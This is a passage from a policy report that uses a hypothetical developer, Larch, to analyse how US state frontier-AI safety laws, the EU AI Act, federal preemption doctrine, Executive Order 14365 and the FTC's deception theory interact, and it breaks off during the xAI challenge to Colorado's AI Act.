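Larch would have more duties if it offered its model in the European Union. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Cooley lists risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting among the obligations that parts of the Act generally share with California's and New York's laws. Larch could therefore use one framework document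 in both the EU and the US if it also covered other risks that concern the EU, such as those to fundamental rights. But it would still have to report separately to the EU's AI Office, and about a wider range of incidents. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure can count in the EU even if nobody is hurt, so Larch might have to report an attack to the EU that it could legally withhold from California.

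### Gaps that more laws don't close

The three laws are similar, and all of them leave out some events, such as a theft of model weights that hasn't yet hurt anyone. They also share the $500 million revenue threshold. A start-up that raised $3 billion from investors and trained a frontier model before selling anything wouldn't need a framework or an Illinois audit, and the accord would bind it only if it chose to join. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

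A threshold makes sense because a full set of audits could ruin a small company whose models are harmless. But revenue and computing power are only rough guides to danger. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), the expert report that California commissioned before it passed SB 53 argued that the state should also consider evaluations of a model's risk and how widely people use the model.

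By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. This matters particularly for the computing threshold, because outsiders can't easily count the operations Larch used to train a model.

### What the duplication costs

Industry groups argue that conflicting state rules cost far more than the extra paperwork. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. According to CFO Dive, CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, so it has a stake in the result, and the calculation also has problems.

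About $39 billion of the savings would come from cheaper government contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion over ten years on professional services, such as consulting and accounting. In its own research, it found that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. It assumes that uniform rules would increase the use of AI by 20%. 20% of 15% is 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. CCIA gives no evidence for the 20% increase, and the government would save the full amount only if contractors passed on all their savings.

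The other $561 billion would come from taxes on a larger economy. CCIA starts with a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. It counts 17.3% of each year's extra output as federal revenue. But CCIA attributes all of that growth to preemption, although Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI. This would make sense only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. If preemption caused a tenth of the growth, this part of the estimate would fall to about $56 billion.

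CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, has also published a version that puts the total at up to $269 billion, with more from procurement and much less from taxes. The large gap between the two totals shows how heavily they depend on their assumptions.

CCIA's count of 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 introduced, comes from a list last updated on July 10 of that year. The count excludes all three frontier laws, which came later. It still suggests that companies selling AI products across the country have many new state laws to review.

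Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output because of a state AI law. That law mainly concerns discrimination by algorithms, so the projection is of little use for estimating the cost of auditing a frontier developer.

Broadband Breakfast points out that the CCIA figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions rather than an independent estimate. There appears to be no independent estimate for the frontier laws either. To give a sense of scale, if 12 companies each spent $50 million a year on duplicate audits, which is a deliberately high guess, they would spend $6 billion in ten years, or 1% of CCIA's figure. The comparison is loose because CCIA was estimating savings for the government, not for companies.

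CCIA's general reasoning is better than its number. A company that must build a different product for each state will release it later, sell each version to fewer customers and face more legal risk. Keith reports that Schruers also worried, at the December debate on preemption, that states would define AI products differently. These concerns are reasonable for AI law as a whole, but they apply less to the three frontier laws, which share their main definitions and don't require Larch to build a different model for each state. Needless duplication is still worth avoiding, and the California expert report that Jackson describes recommended aligning standards across jurisdictions to reduce the burden on developers.

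### When a second check is worth paying for

Some duplication is useful because auditors make mistakes. If two auditors work independently and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, they will both miss it only 9% of the time.

The benefit depends on how independent the auditors are. Auditors who test Larch's filter with the same English list will all miss the French-language hole, however many there are. An auditor who chose different tests would give Larch more protection. The two auditors should also have different incentives, so a second auditor hoping for more work from Larch would add less.

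The comptroller's review of New York City's hiring law and the repeat measurements in Gujarat suggest that second checks find real errors. In both cases, the second checkers collected or examined the evidence themselves, and the company under review hadn't hired them.

Having several enforcers can help for similar reasons. If California's attorney general lacks the staff or the political will to sue Larch, New York's still can. But officials can become less careful when they know others are responsible for the same problem. Each of the four offices that receive Larch's incident report might assume another is investigating.

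Three extra copies of that report all contain Larch's own account, so they don't add three checks. The states could accept a single shared form without losing any scrutiny, as long as every office could read it and at least one had to investigate. Replacing two independent auditors with one would save more money, but it would remove a chance to find out that Larch was wrong.

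## When does federal law override a state verification requirement?

From 2028, Illinois will require Larch to hire an outside auditor every year, unless a valid federal law displaces that duty first. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over any state law that is contrary to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a legal primer for members of Congress, describes several ways in which this can happen:

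- **Express preemption:** Congress writes into a statute that it displaces certain state laws.
- **Field preemption:** Federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that courts infer Congress left no room for the states.
- **Impossibility preemption:** Nobody could obey both the federal law and the state law.
- **Obstacle preemption:** A company could obey both laws, but the state law would frustrate what Congress was trying to achieve.

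Conflict preemption has two forms, impossibility and obstacle preemption. Courts can infer field or conflict preemption even if Congress never mentioned state law. They can also infer either one when a statute has an express preemption clause, so a state law that the clause does not cover may still be preempted.

The leading cases involve avocados, pigs, pacemakers and airbags. Like Illinois's audit, many of them raise the question of whether a state can require its own check of something that federal officials have already checked or have decided not to check.

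### Avocados that passed one test and failed another

An avocado picked too early shrivels or turns rubbery instead of ripening properly, and even an experienced grocer may not be able to spot it in advance. In 1925, California banned the sale of avocados containing less than 8% oil. Federal rules for South Florida avocados, first issued in 1954, based maturity on picking date, size and weight rather than oil content. California therefore turned away some Florida avocados that counted as mature under federal rules.

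The Florida growers sued, but the Supreme Court rejected their preemption argument by five votes to four in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963). They had suggested that a federal certificate should protect fruit from stricter state rules. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, didn't accept that as a general principle, though he agreed that a state can't completely exclude federally licensed commerce. He also found that the growers could obey both laws by leaving the fruit on the trees longer. Compliance would have been impossible if, for example, federal rules had banned avocados with more than 7% oil while California banned those with less than 8%.

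Brennan then considered whether Congress had meant to displace California's test anyway. The federal statute referred to "minimum standards" and allowed different rules for different regions. One day earlier, Congress had passed a tobacco inspection law that called uniform standards "imperative", so it knew how to require uniformity when it wanted to. The avocado standards also came from a committee entirely of Florida growers and handlers, and the Secretary of Agriculture had apparently always followed its advice on maturity. Brennan thought it unreasonable to infer that Congress had let one region's growers take away other states' power to protect consumers.

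Suppose Congress required frontier developers to pass a CAISI test before releasing a model, and didn't mention state law. Larch could still have to undergo Illinois's audit, because it could comply with both requirements. If AI companies had written the federal test, as the growers wrote their federal standards, it would be even harder to argue that Congress meant the test to replace state scrutiny. But the Court treated preparing food for market as a local concern, and Larch would argue that frontier AI is a national one.

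### The presumption against preemption

The majority in the avocado case relied on a presumption that federal law doesn't displace the states' "historic police powers" unless Congress clearly meant it to. These are the states' general powers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their people. The presumption protects the states' role in the federal system and makes Congress responsible for the decision to override state law.

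The Congressional Research Service shows that the Supreme Court applies the presumption against preemption inconsistently. In 2000, the Court declined to apply it to Washington State's rules for oil tankers because the federal government had long regulated shipping. In 2009, the Court applied it to drug labels, although the federal government had regulated them for more than a century. In 2016, the Court suggested that the presumption no longer applies when a statute has an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have since stopped applying it to such statutes, but one still does in areas that states have historically regulated.

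Illinois would argue that its audit protects public safety, the most traditional state responsibility. Larch could answer that frontier models are a matter of national security. Illinois probably has the stronger argument if Congress passes a statute that doesn't mention state audits, but the presumption against preemption won't protect those audits if Congress clearly bars them.

### When nobody could obey both laws

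The Court calls impossibility a "demanding defense", but a company doesn't have to show that it tried every way to comply with both laws. In two cases about generic drugs, *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) and *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), patients said that the drugs should have carried stronger warnings. Federal law required the makers to use the same label as the brand-name drug, so they couldn't add a warning on their own. The patients argued that the makers could have asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change the brand-name label, or stopped selling the drugs. The Court rejected both arguments. The defense would almost never succeed if leaving the market counted as a way to comply.

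These cases help with the problem of classified information in incident reports. If Larch couldn't describe an incident to Illinois without revealing classified information that federal law forbade it to disclose, federal law would override the state's reporting requirement for that information. Larch wouldn't have to stop operating in Illinois or persuade a federal agency to declassify the information.

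The audit would still go ahead. Federal law might prevent Larch from showing its auditor the results of a classified test, but the auditor could count the names on the access list and check whether Larch ran its 500 biology questions.

### When Congress takes over a whole field

Field preemption displaces even state laws that support the federal ones. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), a customer of a federally licensed grain warehouse complained under Illinois law that the warehouse charged unfair prices and kept unsafe elevators. Congress had amended the federal warehouse statute to make the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over licensed warehouses "exclusive". The Court held that Illinois could not regulate matters covered by the federal statute, even with stricter standards.

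Federal control of a field can have limits, as it does in nuclear power. The federal government controls the radiation safety of nuclear plants, so a state can't write its own safety rules for reactors. But in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new plants until there was an adequate way to dispose of their waste, because the state's reasons were economic. In 1990, it let a worker at a nuclear laboratory sue under state law after she said her employer had punished her for reporting safety problems.

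If Congress created a similar licensing system for frontier AI, Illinois's audit requirement would probably be preempted, because the audit's purpose is safety. California might still be able to protect employees who report violations. But a long and detailed federal statute wouldn't be enough by itself to occupy the field. The Court has pointed out that Congress often writes complicated laws without meaning to exclude the states.

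### When a stricter rule is forbidden

In 2008, an undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging, kicking and electrically shocking cows that were too sick to move. California then barred slaughterhouses from buying, receiving or butchering animals that can't walk, and ordered them to euthanize any such animal immediately. But federal rules let a slaughterhouse keep a pig that couldn't walk, slaughter it separately, and sell the meat if a federal inspector approved.

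In *National Meat Assn. v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted California's slaughterhouse rules, even though a slaughterhouse could have obeyed both. It could have euthanized every pig that couldn't walk, since federal law never required it to sell the meat, much as avocado growers could satisfy both state and federal rules by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. But the Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from imposing requirements on a slaughterhouse's premises, facilities and operations that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and California's rules were additional. The vote was 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Meat Association v. Harris*. The advocacy group Public Citizen had urged the Court to apply the presumption against preemption, but the Court didn't address it, according to Public Citizen's *National Meat Ass’n v.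 Harris*.

California had also banned the sale of meat from these animals, and the Humane Society argued that this part of the law should survive because it regulated sales rather than slaughter. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, rejected this argument because it would let a state impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed.

Suppose Congress required an annual compliance audit and barred states from imposing audit requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own. Federal law would then override anything more that Illinois demanded from Larch's auditor, even though Larch could easily satisfy the demand. Illinois couldn't avoid this by banning the sale of models whose developers hadn't met its extra audit requirements. But the clause would cover only audits, so it probably wouldn't override the state's deadline for incident reports.

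Congress could choose other words, and small differences in wording matter. The table lists three common phrases, gives the Court's reading of each as the Congressional Research Service describes it, and applies each phrase to Illinois.

| What the federal clause displaces | How the Court has read the phrase | Likely effect on Illinois's audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State laws "related to" a subject | Broadly, including laws that affect the subject indirectly but significantly | If the subject were frontier AI safety, the audit would fall |
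| State requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones | Stricter rules fall, but rules that match the federal ones in substance survive | Illinois could keep an audit that matched the federal one |
| State rules on a subject that a federal regulation is "covering" | Narrowly, so the federal regulation must deal with most of the subject | The audit would survive until a federal regulation dealt with audits |

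Under the second phrase, a matching state law can have its own remedies. Unless Congress provided otherwise, Illinois could copy a federal audit requirement word for word into state law and sue Larch for violating the state version. Larch would have one standard to meet, but more than one official could enforce it.

### How closely federal officials looked

When a clause compares state requirements with federal ones, courts must also determine what the federal government actually required. This issue led to different outcomes in two cases about the same manufacturer, both under a statute that bars states from imposing medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

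In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had allowed it onto the market because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Reviewers assessed that equivalence rather than safety, and such a review took about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for a full approval. The Court let her suit proceed because the FDA hadn't required the pacemaker to have any particular design, so state law didn't contradict a specific federal requirement.

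*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient during a heart procedure. The FDA had put the device through its full approval process, and Medtronic couldn't make changes that affected safety without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the patient could not use state law to argue that the catheter should have been safer than the version the FDA had approved. He could have sued if Medtronic had violated the federal requirements.

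In June 2026, the Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto, the manufacturer of the weedkiller Roundup, in another case on this subject. John Durnell had used Roundup for two decades before he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a Missouri jury had awarded him $1.25 million because the label didn't warn of cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved that label. Federal law lets states regulate pesticides more strictly than the EPA does, but doesn't let them impose different labeling requirements.

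Michael Herz, a law professor, explains the disagreement in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). The majority thought that approving a label amounts to requiring that label and no other. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought that approval only records the agency's judgment that the label is adequate. In her view, that judgment may be wrong or become outdated, and Missouri required the same thing as federal law, an adequate warning.

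Herz reads the decision narrowly, as being about one provision of one statute. The law firm Dechert reads it more broadly and expects it to affect products under similar statutes, such as over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. Under either reading, a federal agency cannot displace state law merely by declaring a product safe, because Congress still has to provide a preemption clause.

If Congress put such a clause in an AI statute, its effect on the states would depend on what federal officials did with Larch's framework. If they only checked that it covered the required subjects and posted it online, their review would resemble the pacemaker review, and Illinois could argue that no federal requirement governed how well the biology filter must work. But if officials tested the filter, approved it and barred Larch from changing it without permission, a state that demanded a French-language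 test would probably be adding a requirement. People injured with the model's help might also be unable to sue over Larch's failure to test in French.

A thorough federal review can protect the public better at first, but it can also prevent states from correcting what the reviewers missed. If Congress barred all state audits of frontier developers, however, that ban could displace Illinois's audit even if federal officials checked nothing.

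### When a state law gets in the way of a federal plan

Obstacle preemption is the most disputed kind, because judges have to decide what Congress or an agency was trying to achieve. The plaintiff in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) was hurt in a crash in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no driver's airbag. Federal rules at the time let manufacturers choose among airbags, automatic seatbelts and other devices, but she argued under local law that Honda should have chosen the airbag.

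Under a savings clause in the auto safety statute, meeting federal standards didn't exempt anyone from liability under common law, which judges make by deciding cases. Partly because of this clause, the Court found no express preemption. But it still blocked her suit, 5–4, because a legal duty to install airbags would have defeated the Department of Transportation's plan. The department had wanted a mix of devices, to lower costs, encourage better technology and give the public time to accept airbags.

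A federal rule that gives companies a choice doesn't always override state law that would limit that choice. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), federal rules let manufacturers choose between two types of seat belt for certain rear seats. The Supreme Court allowed a suit claiming that Mazda should have chosen the safer type, because the Department of Transportation had offered the choice for fairly minor reasons of design and cost and had no important policy of keeping both types in use.

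In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug argued that the label should have warned more strongly against the method of injection. The manufacturer answered that the FDA had approved the label and that a jury shouldn't second-guess the agency's balance of risks and benefits. The Supreme Court ruled for her, in effect treating the federal label as a minimum that state law could exceed. The manufacturer could have obeyed both laws, because it was free to strengthen the warning without waiting for FDA approval. Her suit also didn't obstruct Congress's goals, because Congress had long known about such suits and had never barred them for prescription drugs.

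Critics think this reasoning gives judges too much freedom. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wants the Court to stop striking down state laws because of purposes that Congress never put into a statute. Theirs was still a minority view when the Congressional Research Service wrote its primer in 2023, and companies can still challenge state laws on the basis of such purposes.

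Suppose a federal AI statute let developers choose between an annual audit and embedded evaluators. If officials offered the choice to compare the two methods before settling on one, Illinois would defeat that purpose by requiring every large developer to have an audit, and Larch could cite *Geier* to argue that federal law overrides the state requirement. If they offered it only because audits seemed a little expensive for some companies, Illinois could cite *Williamson* to defend its requirement.

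### Lying to a federal agency

Federal law may also override a state's attempt to police a company's dealings with a federal agency. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients said that screws in their spines had injured them. They sued a consultant that had helped the manufacturer get the screws onto the market, claiming that the consultant had lied to the FDA about their intended use. They argued that if the consultant had told the truth, the FDA would not have allowed the screws to be sold and the patients would not have received them.

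The Court held that federal law preempted these claims. The relationship between the FDA and the companies it regulates comes from federal law, so the presumption against preemption didn't apply. The FDA had its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and it needed to decide for itself how harshly to use them. If every state could punish companies for leaving something out of their submissions, companies might send the agency far more documents than it wanted.

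If Congress gave CAISI power to demand information and punish lies, Illinois probably couldn't sue Larch for falsely telling CAISI that its filter worked equally well in every language. But if Larch published the same claim in its Illinois release report, the state could sue over the published claim under its own ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor could also examine the filter for state purposes, as long as the audit wasn't a way of punishing Larch for what it had told federal officials.

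CAISI has no such powers now. Lying to federal officials is already a crime, so Larch might still have an argument under *Buckman*, but it would be weaker than the consultant's.

### When the federal government decides not to act

Companies sometimes argue that states shouldn't impose a rule that federal officials considered and rejected. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and the propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker because the engine had no propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them.

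The Court unanimously let the suit proceed. The Coast Guard had found too little evidence to justify one rule for all boats, but it hadn't decided that boats should be free of guards or that states should stay out of the matter, so its decision didn't displace state law. The federal statute did displace any state "law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal rules, but the Court read that phrase as covering statutes and regulations, not common-law suits.

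Federal inaction can displace state law, but only if someone with authority from Congress decides that the activity should remain unregulated. Congress did something like this for airlines in 1978, when it ended most federal control of fares and barred states from regulating them.

The same distinction applies to AI. Neither Congress's failure to pass a bill on AI verification nor CAISI's practice of testing models by agreement affects state law. Federal law doesn't require Larch to be audited, but that doesn't give Larch a right to avoid an audit that a state requires. If Congress let an agency decide whether to make audits compulsory, and the agency concluded that no developer should have to undergo one, Larch would have a much stronger argument that federal law overrides the state requirement.

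### Whether a voluntary accord can override a state law

The White House accord is an even weaker basis for preemption because it is neither an agency rule nor an executive order. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) explains that an agency's rules can override state law only if Congress gave the agency power to make them, and that an executive order can do so only if it is valid.

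Larch might argue that Illinois's compulsory audit interferes with a federal policy of voluntary cooperation. It could cite *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), in which the Court struck down a Massachusetts law penalizing companies that did business with Burma, because the law undercut the president's power to adjust federal sanctions. But a statute had given the president that power, and Congress has passed nothing comparable for the accord.

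*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is less favorable to the states. California had ordered insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The president had made agreements with Germany and other governments that favored settling such claims through a voluntary international commission. The Court struck down California's law 5–4 because it interfered with that policy, although no statute had authorized the agreements. The decision depended on the president's power over foreign relations, so it offers little support for letting a domestic accord with six companies override state law. It could matter if the United States agreed with another government on how to test frontier models.

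For now, signing the accord doesn't excuse a company from Illinois's audit.

### Congress can't simply order states not to legislate

If Congress decides to displace state audit requirements, it has to do so by regulating people or companies, because it can't give orders to state legislatures. A 1992 federal law barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey wanted to allow it, and in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban. The Court saw no difference in principle between forcing a state to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one.

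Defenders of the federal ban argued that it was ordinary preemption. The Court answered that a preemption provision must be best read as regulating private parties, by giving them rights or imposing restrictions on them. The betting provision did neither. Congress could have banned sports betting directly, but instead it told states what their own laws could allow.

The difference can be hard to see from the wording. The airline law of 1978 is valid because it gives a right to private companies, though it is worded like an order to states: no state may enact or enforce laws on fares, routes or services. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court reads the law as giving airlines a federal right to make those decisions, subject only to federal limits.

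A statute could therefore give frontier developers the right to undergo only the audits that federal law requires, and Larch could invoke that right in court against Illinois. Congress could probably do this even if federal law required no audits, much as it freed airlines from state control of fares without setting fares itself. A law that merely barred the Illinois legislature from passing bills about AI, without giving developers a right, would be much easier to challenge under *Murphy*.

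### What follows while there is no federal AI safety statute

Because there is no federal AI safety statute, there is no clause expressly overriding Illinois's audit requirement, no federal licensing system occupying the field, and no federal audit program for the state to obstruct. Federal laws on other subjects can still override part of a state requirement. For example, a secrecy law might excuse Larch from revealing a classified detail in an incident report, but it would not excuse Larch from having its controls audited.

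Larch could still challenge the audit on other constitutional grounds. In the avocado case, the Court rejected preemption but sent the growers' separate claim, that California's test unreasonably burdened interstate trade, back to the lower court. But unless a court blocks the Illinois law or the state changes it, Larch should plan to comply.

That could change quickly, because Congress can override a state law that is already in force. If it passed a statute in 2027 that validly barred state audits, Larch might never have to undergo the Illinois audit. If the statute set only minimum federal requirements, Larch could have to meet both those and Illinois's.

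## Can state AI laws be overturned without an act of Congress?

Yes, but only a court can do it. Federal officials can sue a state, withhold grants from it, or warn companies that obeying its law could break a federal one. In December 2025, President Trump told his officials to try all three. But the state law stays in force until a judge blocks it or the state changes it.

### What the president ordered

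In July 2025, the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in early December Republicans dropped a similar measure from the annual defense bill, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14365 about a week later, on December 11. Its text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gives federal agencies these instructions until Congress passes one:

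- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must also make states with laws on that list ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
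- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when existing consumer protection law preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

The order doesn't give companies any rights they can enforce in court. If Illinois sued Larch for skipping its audit, Larch couldn't use the order as a defense.

The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. But the Commerce Department's list must include laws that may compel developers "to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all require disclosures and reports, so officials could list these laws if they thought those requirements were unconstitutional.

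### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on January 9, 2026. To win a case against a state law, it has to show, just as a company would, that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Showing that the law is onerous or contradicts the president's policy isn't enough.

A company is often a better plaintiff than the federal government. If Illinois's law violates anyone's freedom of speech, it violates Larch's, so a judge might ask how the law has injured the United States. The department can avoid much of this problem by joining or supporting a company's lawsuit, as it did for xAI in Colorado and Minnesota.

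In October 2026, Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged the group into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's six functions, including organizing criminal cases against people who misuse AI. It also coordinates the civil suits the department brings. The new task force can still challenge state laws, but that is only part of its work.

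### Broadband money and the FCC

The Commerce Department missed its March 11, 2026, deadline for the list of onerous laws. The order's broadband condition applies to states whose laws are on that list, and its 90-day deadline for the FCC starts only when the department publishes the list.

The broadband money comes from a roughly $42 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet service. The order targets the money states have left after paying to build networks.

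The federal government often attaches conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But a condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, it must relate to the purpose of the grant, and it can't be so severe that the state has no real choice. In 2012, the Court decided that Congress had broken the last of these rules by threatening to take all the Medicaid funding of any state that refused to expand the program.

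Congress wrote the conditions in both cases. An agency can impose a condition only if Congress has authorized it, and the 2021 broadband law doesn't mention state AI laws. In 2025, senators considered linking broadband money to a pause in state AI regulation, then voted 99–1 to drop the idea. A state that lost its money could argue that the administration was imposing a condition the Senate had rejected.

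The administration could answer that the Commerce Department has discretion over leftover funds, and that conflicting AI rules discourage the applications that make fast networks worth building. The connection between AI rules and networks seems weak, because California could regulate chatbots strictly and still lay cable efficiently. The order also limits the funding condition to what federal law allows.

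Even a lawful funding condition wouldn't overturn a state's AI law, because the state could give up the money and keep the law. The threat of losing money may have more effect on legislators who haven't yet passed an AI law, especially in states with small budgets.

A more basic problem is that the FCC can't preempt state law without authority from Congress, however useful it considers its policy. The Supreme Court explained this in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had told states how to calculate the depreciation of telephone equipment, which affects what customers pay. The Court held that states could ignore the FCC's method when setting rates for local calls, because Congress had left local service to them.

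A later dispute resembles the AI one more closely. In 2018, the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favoring some websites over others, and barred states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but threw out the ban on state rules, and California's net neutrality law survived. The FCC had disclaimed the authority to regulate providers in this way, and without that authority it couldn't preempt the states.

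Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio. People reach Larch's model through the internet, but they reach their banks that way too, and the FCC doesn't regulate banking. Since 2024, courts have also had to decide what a statute authorizes without deferring to the agency's interpretation. The FCC could argue that AI is becoming part of communications networks, but a rule about testing AI models for biological weapons risks would be hard to justify on that basis.

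The FCC had raised the subject before Trump's order, in a proceeding on barriers to building wired networks. EPIC objected in December 2025 to what it called an attempt to preempt state AI policy. A valid FCC standard could affect the frontier laws more than anything else in the order, because it would cover the same reports and disclosures.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC at least has a relevant statute in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. In a proposed policy statement issued on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, the commission argued that some state AI laws conflict with that ban.

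Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the FTC's starting premise that AI companies have told users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to do what users ask and answer accurately. A company may therefore deceive users if it secretly steers a system toward some other goal, such as an ideological one. Mistakes that come from the limits of the technology aren't deceptive, though misrepresenting how often they happen could be.

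The FTC also points out that Congress created no exception for companies following state law, according to National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026). If a state required secret steering, a company couldn't obey both the state and Section 5. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) called Colorado's AI law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

Suppose a bank uses Larch's model to rank loan applicants. Colorado could hold Larch liable if the rankings discriminated, so Larch adjusts the model to narrow the gap between racial groups. The bank still believes the model ranks people only by how likely they are to repay. Under the FTC's theory, Larch may have deceived the bank, and complying with Colorado's law is no defense.

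But Larch could tell the bank about the adjustment. The FTC accepts that a truthful disclosure can prevent deception, although a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough. As long as Colorado allows the disclosure, Larch can obey both laws. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might instead argue obstacle preemption, on the grounds that laws like Colorado's encourage changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument would be hard to win, because the FTC would be objecting to conduct that the state law encourages but does not require.

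EPIC's first argument is that only Congress can displace state AI laws, and that the FTC can't do it by adopting a "politically charged interpretation" of its powers. EPIC is right about the FTC's statement, which has no legal force of its own. But the argument doesn't fully answer the FTC's claim that the conflict comes from a statute Congress passed in 1914. If a state did require companies to deceive people, a court could find that federal law overrode that requirement without a new act of Congress.

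EPIC also argues that obeying a state law isn't deceptive, because reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law. It says discrimination by an algorithm is probably itself an unfair practice under Section 5, and cites the FTC's case against Rite Aid. The commission had found that the pharmacy chain's facial recognition system caused substantial injury to customers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people. This reply is strong where a state law prohibits something federal law also prohibits, but weaker if a state demands an unusual change that customers in other states wouldn't expect.

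The government once took a narrower view of what informal FTC action can do. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine sued a cigarette maker for advertising "light" cigarettes that it allegedly knew gave smokers as much tar and nicotine as ordinary ones. The company argued that the suit would interfere with FTC policies on reporting tar and nicotine. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* sided with the smokers, and so did the Supreme Court, 5–4. The current dispute differs in that Altria said the FTC had permitted its conduct, whereas the FTC now says that Section 5 forbids what Colorado may require. Still, courts are unlikely to find that a state law conflicts with federal law just because the commission says it does.

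The proposal has drawn other criticism. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) faults it for doing little to make the case for preemption, as the order had asked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a comment with other organizations arguing that the statement violates the First Amendment by making the commission a judge of which AI answers are accurate (EFF, 2026). The FTC would probably respond that it is policing misleading claims made to customers, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

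Public comments closed on July 31, and the statement was still a proposal on August 31. If the commission adopts it, companies will know more about whom the FTC plans to investigate, but state laws will remain as enforceable as before. The uncertainty could still be costly for a company, which might face a Colorado lawsuit if it doesn't adjust its model and a federal investigation if it does.

None of this helps Larch much against the frontier laws. Hiring an auditor, reporting an incident or publishing a framework doesn't change the model's answers. The biology filter does, because it blocks some requests, but Larch describes the filter in its published framework and users can see when a request is refused. The FTC's theory would fit better if Larch's model gave subtly wrong answers to dangerous questions while appearing to help. No frontier law requires that, and Larch could satisfy all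 three by refusing openly.

### Colorado rewrites its law before a judge rules

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing. The legislature postponed the start date to June 30, 2026.

xAI sued in April 2026. It claimed that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its chatbot, Grok, tells people, and by making it speak about discrimination on the state's terms. It also claimed that the act regulated business outside Colorado and that key terms were too vague to follow.

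The Justice Department joined the case later that month with a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts government discrimination. The act required companies to guard against unequal outcomes, but exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that Colorado was pushing companies to treat people differently because of race and sex, while approving discrimination that served purposes the state liked. The department may have chosen this claim partly for tactical reasons, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private suits over equal protection.

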